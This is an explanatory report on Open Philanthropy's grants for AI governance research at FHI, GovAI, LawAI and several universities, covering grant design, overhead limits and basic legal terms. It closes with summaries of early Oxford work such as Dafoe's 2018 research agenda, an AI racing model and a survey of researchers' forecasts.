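# University centers and legal scholarship on AI governance funded by Open Philanthropy, other than Georgetown's CSET

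## The funder, the kinds of host and the legal terms

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies decide what developers of artificial intelligence may build, who checks it, and who pays when it does harm. It draws on law, political science, economics and computer science. Much of the early research came from a few university groups and nonprofits, and the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded a good deal of it.

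Three organizations matter most to this subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left the university in 2021. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent legal research organization. Some law schools and university labs received smaller grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a much larger Open Philanthropy project, is discussed only for comparison.

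### Open Philanthropy

Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. A research center that relied on Open Philanthropy therefore relied indirectly on them. In *Our Story*, the couple date their foundation, Good Ventures, to 2011. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's employees found and investigated grants, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes them as having been "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of Open Philanthropy's history.

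Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It took that name in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it had begun to advise donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from those other donors in 2024 and more than double that in 2025. This report uses the old name for grants made under it.

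Coefficient Giving dates its work on AI safety to 2015, when it gave $1,186,000 to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, and funded mostly by Elon Musk. On 6 May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who had helped to start Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. His concern was "transformative AI", which he defined roughly, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more.

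Karnofsky made the case for funding policy research in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to work through different scenarios and ask how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in each. But he was nervous about funding this work, because he thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, and he worried that people with grants to talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract attention and so hasten bad rules. He therefore looked for institutions that could produce credible public analysis of whether and when government should step in, even if they ended up arguing against it for the foreseeable future. This describes scholarship more than advocacy, which helps explain why universities looked attractive. But he announced a commitment mainly of senior staff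 time, and he saw few grants that were ready to make.

### Why the subject had no academic home

There were few organizations to fund. Open Philanthropy's brief investigation from 2015, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists five small institutes that worked on risks from AI. FHI had an annual budget of about $1 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to mathematical work on AI safety, took in about $1.2 million in 2014. The other three, at Cambridge, Stanford and in Boston, were too new to have budget figures. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition was already inviting proposals for centers on AI policy, which would work out which policies were worth studying, what criteria to judge them by, and how AI development would unfold under each.

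FHI's history suggests why universities had not set up such centers on their own. In his memoir *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, calls it surprising that FHI ever started. He writes that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI had none of these. It started because one donor, James Martin, liked the idea. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff produced the promised deliverables while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about.

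Sandberg is describing 2005, but AI governance met his four conditions little better a decade later. A law professor could write about liability for driverless cars and an economist about automation and wages, each for colleagues who knew how to judge the work. No discipline was responsible for the question of how states should prepare for a technology that did not yet exist. Luke Muehlhauser, who came to direct Open Philanthropy's AI governance program, writes in *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* that relatively few people in AI governance shared the funder's interest in transformative AI, because such issues are speculative, lie beyond most planning horizons, and may be impossible to forecast or act on until later. Computer science departments offered no home for this work either. Karnofsky found that machine learning as a field gave its leading researchers little incentive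 to engage with long-term risks. The work therefore began in improvised arrangements, as it did at GovAI. According to GovAI, its founder Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, built on a research group at Yale from 2016 and a program at Oxford from 2017. The Oxford program was housed in FHI, which belonged to a philosophy faculty.

These accounts deserve some skepticism, since one comes from a funder explaining why its money was needed and the other from a veteran of an institute that fell out with its university. Academics did respond to offers of funding. The 2015 competition drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, FHI won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council, a very conventional academic funder, for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty.

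Money alone did not bring the particular research that Open Philanthropy wanted. Of the 37 projects that the competition funded, six concerned policy or strategy. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged it unlikely that it would have funded any of the six directly, though with low confidence, since nobody there had examined them in depth. It also reported a growing worry about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. Academics were interested, but no discipline would hire, promote and fund a person for working on the governance of advanced AI as such, so scholars had good career reasons to shift the topic toward work that an existing discipline would reward.

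### Three kinds of host

A research group needs a host: a legal body that employs its people and holds its money. Three kinds recur.

| Host | Who employs the staff | Who approves hiring and spending | What output earns rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| University unit | The university | Appointment panels, the faculty and the central administration | Papers and books that a discipline recognizes |
| Independent research nonprofit | The nonprofit itself | Its director, under its own board | Whatever serves the mission and persuades donors, from papers to trained researchers |
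| Think tank | The think tank | Its executives, under a board | Reports, briefings and testimony that officials use |

FHI is an example of the first row. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that candidates had to produce work those outsiders could follow. It was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Money was held in a Philosophy Faculty account, and staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into it after the funder and the university had both approved the grant. As for rewards, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done more to fulfill grants than to answer the questions the institute existed for. FHI also benefited from being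 part of a university. When it began to offer doctoral scholarships in 2018, it could draw on students already at Oxford in law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology, which a freestanding office cannot do.

An independent nonprofit is overseen by a board instead of a faculty. GovAI's board members come from academia, philanthropy and policy, and the achievements it advertises are similarly mixed. They include articles in *Science* and *International Organization*, but also newspaper op-eds, fellowships, and alumni who now work in governments and AI companies. A university promotion committee would give most weight to the journal articles. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists a similar range of work. The institute, which grew from 20 to 28 staff that year, does legal research, consults for governments and companies, and trains newcomers. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European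 AI Office on a code of practice for general-purpose AI models and testified before the European Parliament. But a nonprofit has to run its own payroll and find its own premises, and with no tuition income or permanent posts, losing a main donor can force it to close. Karnofsky's worry about attention-seeking also applies more strongly where donors, rather than scholars in a discipline, decide what counts as success.

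Think tanks are usually nonprofits, like GovAI and LawAI, but they tend to be larger and older, cover many subjects and write mainly for officials. Open Philanthropy once gave the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organization, $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. One executive made this decision, which at Oxford would have involved a faculty and an administration. A single gift is weak evidence about think tanks in general, and it doesn't show how hard RAND's researchers find it to hire.

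Some groups fit more than one category. CSET is part of Georgetown University, but GovAI lists it alongside RAND as a think tank. Both descriptions are fair, because the university employs CSET's staff and CSET produces the kind of work that officials reward. When a group gets into trouble over hiring or money, who employs its staff usually matters more than what the group is called.

### Seven legal terms

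Legal research on AI mostly asks who should pay after something goes wrong, and which public body may set rules beforehand.

The first question falls largely under tort law. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. If a man cuts down a tree and it lands on his neighbor's car, the neighbor can sue him herself. The case involves no prosecutor and doesn't require a contract between them.

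Most accident claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a supermarket leaves a puddle of milk in an aisle all afternoon and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The customer has to show that the store owed shoppers a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the injury. If the customer had slipped half a minute after the spill, while a clerk was already bringing a mop, they would probably recover nothing for the same injury, because the store was taking reasonable care.

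Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. In many American states, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and was on a leash. The victim must still prove that this dog caused the injury. The difference between strict liability and negligence matters most when careful people cause serious harm, because under negligence the victim then bears the loss. Negligence also requires a judge or jury to decide what a reasonable AI developer would have done, at a time when developers themselves disagree about it. Strict liability avoids that question, but it makes developers pay whether or not they were careful.

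Judges built most of tort law case by case. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as one requiring drivers to wear seat belts, and it can override judge-made law.

Statutes often leave the detail to an agency, a government body with authority over a particular subject. A county health department, for example, can enforce hygiene rules and close a dirty restaurant kitchen, but it has no power over the restaurant's rent because no statute gave it any. Much legal writing on AI is about how far an existing agency's powers extend to a technology that the legislature had never heard of when it granted them.

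When a statute is unclear, a court may defer to a government agency's reading of it. For example, a town might ban "vehicles" from a park, and the parks department might fine someone for riding an electric scooter there. If the rider goes to court, the judge defers if she accepts the department's reading because it runs the park, rather than working out the meaning of "vehicle" herself. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the general duty of federal judges to defer to agencies on unclear statutes, though judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

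Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A cereal company, for example, can use the same nutrition panel in all fifty states because federal law stops states from requiring a different one. The stakes are larger for AI because several states have written their own rules for developers, and a federal statute could override those rules with or without replacing them.

### When a paper counts as funded

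It is often hard to tell which money paid for which article, because funders usually pay the institutions that employ the authors. A paper counts below as funded by Open Philanthropy only where a grant record, an acknowledgment or the recipient's own statement documents the link. Where the only known link is that an author worked at an institute with Open Philanthropy money, the paper is described that way. Work with no known link is included only where it is needed to explain the debate. Muehlhauser, in the review of his own program, also credited AI governance work that he thought had improved the odds of a good outcome, whether or not his employer had paid for it.

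Open Philanthropy's grants database has eight entries for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), including $30,000 for a survey of economists and $1,995,425 for general support, which FHI could spend on any part of its work. The survey grant can be matched to an identifiable piece of research, but the general support entry shows only that FHI had the money, not which papers it paid for. FHI also drew on European and private funds.

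"No known link" means only that nobody has published a link, because the public record of grants is incomplete. Since the renaming, Coefficient Giving has shown a set of featured grants for each of its funds instead of one central database. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* tallied the public grants but could not put a total on the nonpublic ones.

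## Choosing a host and structuring the grant

The table covers Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI and GovAI, to university research on AI governance and trends, and to legal work on AI. The record is incomplete, but it shows where Open Philanthropy placed its governance money and on what terms. Most rows come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages or from copies on the site of its main donor, Good Ventures, such as *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

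Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, fills some gaps. For example, its *Legal Priorities Project — General Support* gives a date that is missing from the funder's page. The site is also the only source for three amounts. It marks the small grant to the University of Pavia as verified. But its *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* carries a warning that the $600,000 amount failed a source check, and its *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* is flagged as needing attention. The table labels those two amounts "unconfirmed". A dash means the record gives no date or length, and "direct" means it lists no intermediary.

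| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose | Paying route | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale University | 2017 | $299,320 (two gifts) | — | Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Oxford | — | £323,646 ($429,770) | — | Dafoe's research at FHI | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | Mar 2017 | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | — | General support | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
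| FHI | Jul 2018 | $12,250,810 committed | 3 years | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | — | £1,298,023 ($1,586,224, two grants) | — | Research Scholars Programme | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | Feb 2020 | $939,263 | — | Doctoral positions | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | 2021 | $3,121,861 | 2 years | Early-career researchers | University of Oxford | Open Philanthropy |
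| FHI | — | $400,000 | — | Administration and operations | Effective Ventures Foundation UK | Open Philanthropy |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | 3 years | Two fellows, research, meetings | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2020 | $450,000 | — | General support | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Dec 2021 | $2,537,600 | 2 years | Research and training | Centre for Effective Altruism | Open Philanthropy |
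| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | — | General support | Direct | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | Oct 2024 | $2,500,000 | — | General support | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Nov 2024 | $400,000 | 2 years | General support | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Nov 2024 | $600,000 (unconfirmed) | 3 years | General support | Direct | Longterm Wiki |
| GovAI | Feb 2025 | $2,995,207 (two grants, unconfirmed) | — | General support | Direct | Longterm Wiki |
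| GovAI | Feb 2025 | $441,613 | — | Research and training | Direct | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | Jun 2025 | $2,800,000 | — | General support | Direct | Good Ventures |
| MIT | Nov 2020 | $550,688 | — | Neil Thompson's research on AI trends | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT | Mar 2022 | $13,277,348 | 4 years | Same, with new staff | Direct | Good Ventures |
| MIT | Jul 2023 | $2,911,324 | 4 years | Same | Direct | Good Ventures |
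| MIT | 2025 | $3,600,000 (gift) | — | Same | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| Legal Priorities Project (now LawAI) | Jun 2023 | $170,000 | — | General support | Direct | Open Philanthropy; date from Longterm Wiki |
| Legal Priorities Project | Aug 2023 | $75,000 | — | Summer fellowship in law and AI | Direct | Open Philanthropy; date from Longterm Wiki |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | — | $846,265 | — | Operating costs, building the field of AI law | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
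| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Mar 2025 | £4,251,555 ($5,423,018) | 4 years | A technical AI governance program | University of Oxford | Good Ventures |
| Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Jun 2025 | $2,725,000 | — | Noam Kolt's Governance of AI Lab | Direct | Good Ventures; date from Longterm Wiki |
| Touro College & University System | — | $19,783 | — | Gabriel Weil's legal research | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
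| San José State University | — | $39,000 | — | Yan Zhang's research on AI forecasting and governance | Direct | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Pavia | Feb 2023 | €22,000 ($23,245) | — | A course on law, ethics and AI | Direct | Longterm Wiki |

Two recipients received much more than the rest. FHI's eight grants add up to $20.4 million, counting the economist survey and a biosecurity grant of $115,652 that the table leaves out. The four grants for Thompson's lab at MIT add up to $20.3 million. GovAI received about $12.2 million according to Open Philanthropy's records, including $50,532 for a workshop and $19,200 for a research assistant, which are listed separately. Its total is $15.8 million if both unconfirmed entries are right. Even that may be too low, because the June 2025 record mentions support from May 2025 that matches no row in the table.

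Legal research received much less. The grants to UCLA, the Legal Priorities Project, Vista, Hebrew University, Touro and Pavia total about $5.4 million, half of which went to Hebrew University. The Oxford Martin program received roughly as much in a single grant. The Legal Priorities Project's $245,000 could not have funded LawAI's 28 people for long, so LawAI must have drawn most of its money from other donors or from unpublished grants.

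### The case for FHI in 2017

*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) is Open Philanthropy's fullest explanation of its choice of host. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He counted more work from Bostrom among the grant's main potential benefits. He also credited FHI's researchers with breadth, philosophical sophistication and values aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. FHI was collaborating with Google DeepMind on technical safety work, and it could use money immediately. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and track record.

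Open Philanthropy described several weaknesses at FHI in its write-up. A substantial fraction of FHI's most impactful work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. He gave junior staff relatively little guidance, and nobody else acted as principal investigator, the senior academic who normally directs a research team. Open Philanthropy therefore warned that the impact of more money might "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the funding could produce far less than double the result. It described Bostrom's use of his time as a deliberate choice and not obviously a bad one. It also thought FHI had little experience of policy analysis and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology, though it hoped recent hires would help with the technical gap.

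These reservations applied directly to the planned use of the money. £1 million was for reserves, and FHI planned to spend the remaining £620,452 on new junior staff, the group that lacked supervision. FHI also had little of the policy expertise that Karnofsky wanted, and the grant makes sense mainly because there were few alternatives. It also served Open Philanthropy's separate interest in growing the effective altruism community, so the part of the case that rests on shared values carries less weight for a reader who doesn't share that interest.

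Open Philanthropy listed questions to ask later: whom FHI had hired, what they had produced, whether the reserves had been useful, and whether FHI had won other grants. Its short public write-up of the much larger 2018 award did not answer them. By 2020 it was explaining even less. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amounts of the grants for FHI's doctoral positions and for GovAI ($450,000) by aggregating its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy referred readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons.

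### Following a professor and inviting applications

At Yale, Open Philanthropy funded a person more than an institution. Its two gifts supported research led by Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science, who planned to do part of the work at FHI over the following year. The money covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as his salary, relocation and health insurance related to the move to Oxford. Open Philanthropy then made another gift directly to the University of Oxford for his work at FHI. Funding Dafoe in this way let the research continue without interruption when he changed hosts, and helped bring a political scientist into an institute that was short of policy experience.

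UCLA's law school received $1,536,222 for fellowships under two professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, they planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold workshops. The grant comes to about $256,000 per fellow per year, but the fellows' pay was presumably much lower, since the grant also had to cover the workshops and other research costs.

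Parson had received a similar grant two months before. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017) describes a grant of $776,095 for "one or two fellows" over three years to study the governance of deliberate interventions in the climate. That is about $259,000 per fellow-year with one fellow, or $129,000 with two. The later grant thus reused this design with a scholar Open Philanthropy already knew, at about twice the total cost.

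Compared with FHI in 2017, this design has the advantage that each fellow works under a professor in an established discipline. A three-year fellowship is also easy to end, but the law school then has no obligation to keep working on the subject. Continued work would depend on one or two professors staying interested and remaining at the school. At MIT, Open Philanthropy tested the arrangement with a small grant in 2020 before expanding it. That grant paid Thompson's group to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, gather data on the performance and computing needs of machine learning methods, and estimate the cost of deep learning projects. Sixteen months later he received 24 times as much, about $3.3 million a year, to hire staff and expand the lab.

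Later, hosts could also apply for grants themselves. Kolt's lab won its grant through an open request for proposals on AI governance. So did the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, which received $443,732 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. An open call can reach a lab in Jerusalem that a small staff in San Francisco might have missed, but it takes a lot of staff time. The funder closed the call on 25 January 2026 and shifted more of its staff to looking for gaps, according to the copy of its announcement in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. It expected to hold more calls but had not decided when.

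### General support, restricted grants and reserves

FHI's 2017 grant shows how general support can protect a university unit against gaps in income. FHI cost about £1 million a year to run, and most of its income came from academic grants, which arrive in large, unpredictable lumps. Its unrestricted reserves of about £327,000 would have covered roughly 4 months of costs if all other income had stopped. Adding £1 million brought them to £1.327 million, enough for about 16 months if costs stayed flat, though FHI was planning to hire.

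With the larger reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for a decision on a grant application. It could also keep a researcher whose grant had run out while the next one was pending. A project grant rarely allows either, because the money has to be spent on the project.

The Oxford Martin grant is restricted to creating a program in technical AI governance, which supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty whose technical analysis can help people govern AI. It provides £4,251,555 over four years, or about £1.06 million a year, roughly what the whole of FHI cost in 2017. A donor to a university with thousands of staff can hardly avoid some restriction, because money for "any part of its work" could be spent anywhere in the university. But the program's director cannot shift the money to another question if it comes to look more important in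 the third year.

Small organizations can get both general support and restricted grants. The Legal Priorities Project received $170,000 for general support and, two months later, $75,000 that it could spend only on a summer fellowship. General support can also have a planned use. GovAI's $450,000 counted as general support, although GovAI had already said it would use the money to host two senior researchers and a postdoc. A funder can keep some control over general support by releasing it in stages. GovAI's 2023 grant was $1,500,000 after Open Philanthropy revised it in March 2024, and $3,000,000 after another revision that July.

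### Money conditional on hiring

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years, or almost £4.5 million a year. FHI had been spending about £1 million a year in 2017 and could not have used the money without hiring many more people, so Open Philanthropy made part of it conditional on successful hiring (*Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*). The largest parts were for a training program led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and in the AI governance program that became GovAI.

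By its last published revision, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810. It revised the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. The page gives no exchange rate for the whole award, but at the rates Open Philanthropy used for its other grants in Oxford, the ceiling is between $16 million and $18 million, so it had committed roughly 70 to 75 percent of that.

The condition protected the funder from leaving millions idle in a university account, and it gave FHI a promise it could plan around. But it relied on FHI controlling its own hiring. Oxford employed the staff, and a hiring freeze later left part of the award unspent. A grantmaker using this design at a university should first find out who can approve a post, and perhaps get that person's agreement in writing.

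### Paying through a third party

Open Philanthropy sent some of its money for Oxford researchers through outside charities instead of the university. In May 2020, when GovAI was still part of FHI and not a separate legal entity, Open Philanthropy sent GovAI's $450,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American nonprofit that helps university research groups with hiring and purchases. In December 2021, when GovAI had just become independent, it received $2,537,600 through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. FHI itself received $400,000 for administration and operations through another charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, but its 2021 grant for early-career researchers went through the university.

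Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for choosing these routes. GovAI's need for a host is enough to explain how its payments were routed. FHI could have been funded through Oxford, which was already receiving other grants for it. Open Philanthropy probably chose another route for speed, since one small grant had required 308 emails from FHI's staff.

An intermediary can pay for a visitor's flight or an assistant's contract without a faculty committee's approval. But the people it hires are its employees, not the university's, so they have no automatic right to a university office, library access or visa sponsorship. University administrators also see less of what their institute is doing, which may worsen relations that are already poor.

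### Limits on university overhead

Universities charge outside funders indirect costs, or overhead, for buildings, libraries, payroll and other shared services. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs, which are the costs of the project itself. Overhead can therefore make up at most one-eleventh of the total request, or $10 of a $110 request.

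One-eleventh of the Oxford Martin grant is £386,505 over four years, or about £97,000 a year. The total divides exactly by 11, as it would if Oxford had budgeted for the full 10%, but one in eleven totals would do so by chance.

Other funders have similar limits. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) also caps them at 10% for universities, and Carnegie Mellon University lists the Gates Foundation at 10% for American universities and the Ford Foundation at 20%. The universities object that their real costs are higher. In *Challenges to Full-Cost Recovery*, the University of California, which includes UCLA, argues that a university cannot keep covering the gap in the long run and still maintain its research facilities.

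Since November 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences has required overhead of at least 15% on most foundation grants, according to its *Indirect Costs*. On a project with $1 million of direct costs, Coefficient Giving would allow $100,000 of overhead and Harvard would require $150,000. The professor would have to cover the other $50,000 from discretionary funds, ask for a waiver, or move costs that the university normally pays, such as rent and administrators' salaries, into the project budget. Calling the money a gift wouldn't help, since Harvard charges 15% on gifts too. But it exempts student support and most postdoctoral fellowships, so fellowships are easier to fund for a foundation that caps overhead.

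Listing costs as direct costs in the grant budget may satisfy both the university and the funder, because Coefficient Giving counts as overhead only costs that can't be assigned to a specific project. For costs that can be assigned, the cap changes how the university labels them more than what the funder pays. When costs really are shared across projects, the host loses money on every grant it accepts, so its administrators have less reason to give the group extra help.

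The policy also bars the main recipient from charging overhead on money it passes to another organization, so a university acting as an intermediary receives no overhead for administering those funds. An earlier version, titled Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, did not include this rule. The 10% limit applies only to universities and community colleges. An independent nonprofit with general support can spend the grant on rent and accounting, as GovAI has been able to do since it left Oxford.

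## What the Oxford governance group produced before 2021

The Oxford group that Open Philanthropy funded was small. When Dafoe launched the Governance of AI Program at FHI in 2017, his colleagues included Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist from Yale. Another colleague, Carrick Flynn, had a Yale law degree and had come to FHI as a volunteer doing the lowest-level office tasks. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) counted five full-time researchers, plus affiliates from universities such as Yale and ETH Zurich. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people, presumably including some of the affiliates. The program became FHI's largest team before leaving the university in 2021.

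GovAI claimed more than ten research outputs for 2018 and named Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. This links Open Philanthropy to the group, but not to any particular paper. Some of the work now associated with the group is also older than the program.

### The 2018 research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) tried to set out what the new field should study. He asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI company concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to build them safely. Dafoe defined AI governance as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

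He divided the field into three clusters and compared each to part of planning a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how fast it is improving, and what it would take to make it safe, much as a city's planners need to know the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers domestic politics, the international economy and international security, including the danger of a race between countries. He compared it to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses. "AI ideal governance" covers the values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate, and corresponds to the city's master plan.

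Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove.
- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values.
- Competition could force everyone, step by step, to give up what they care about in order to keep up.

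Dafoe treated all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall largely on people who did not cause them. Externalities are the usual economic argument for liability and regulation, but the agenda covers law only briefly. The technical cluster takes up 19 pages, politics 14 and ideal governance four, while the part on public opinion and regulation is shorter than a page. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe later added a fourth heading, "policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term actions.

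Dafoe said that the agenda focused on extreme risks because he was addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He thanked Karnofsky and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for their comments, and he cited Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI before adopting a broader one, covering any radical change in welfare, wealth or power. This helps explain why the program could pursue subjects that no discipline would have rewarded, but it doesn't show that the funder dictated the questions. GovAI says that the agenda helped define and shape the field, which is plausible, though GovAI is judging its own work.

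### A model of competing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), FHI's best-known formal work on governance, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It came out four years before the program began. Open Philanthropy had not yet started funding AI safety, so it cannot have paid for the paper.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning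 than skipping precautions does.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its own AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

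If every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ. This is worth doing only if Δ is smaller than *e* times the leader's safety, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes 20% of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 80%.

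In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then know they can win only by cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Disaster risk, no information | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
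| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. More information does not always increase the risk, however. In the bottom row, where skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

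This result concerns information about capability, so it isn't a case against transparency in general. In the model, no regulator or rival can see how careful a team is being and respond, so it has no bearing on rules that make developers disclose their safety practices. The paper also warns that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which it favors because trust lowers enmity. The numbers depend on strong simplifications: one winner takes everything, all teams dislike each other equally, and each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. The model can show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, and that teams can choose a dangerous race even when all of them fear the disaster, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is.

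### Surveys of researchers and the public

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts from a survey of machine learning researchers. Katja Grace worked at FHI and at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and her co-authors included Dafoe and Zhang, then both at Yale. They invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The replies came in May and June 2016, before Dafoe had a program at Oxford.

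The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three points on a probability curve. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average showed a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. The 50% date was 30 years away for researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

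Another group of respondents got a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. On average, they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so the 77-year gap between the two groups' answers makes little sense as a forecast. The respondents' answers also changed with whether the survey gave them a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. Dafoe wrote in the agenda that these forecasts were not especially reliable, since nobody had shown that the respondents were good at stating probabilities, but he still used them to argue that radical change within a decade or two was a real possibility. That use is defensible because it requires only that informed people did not rule the possibility out.

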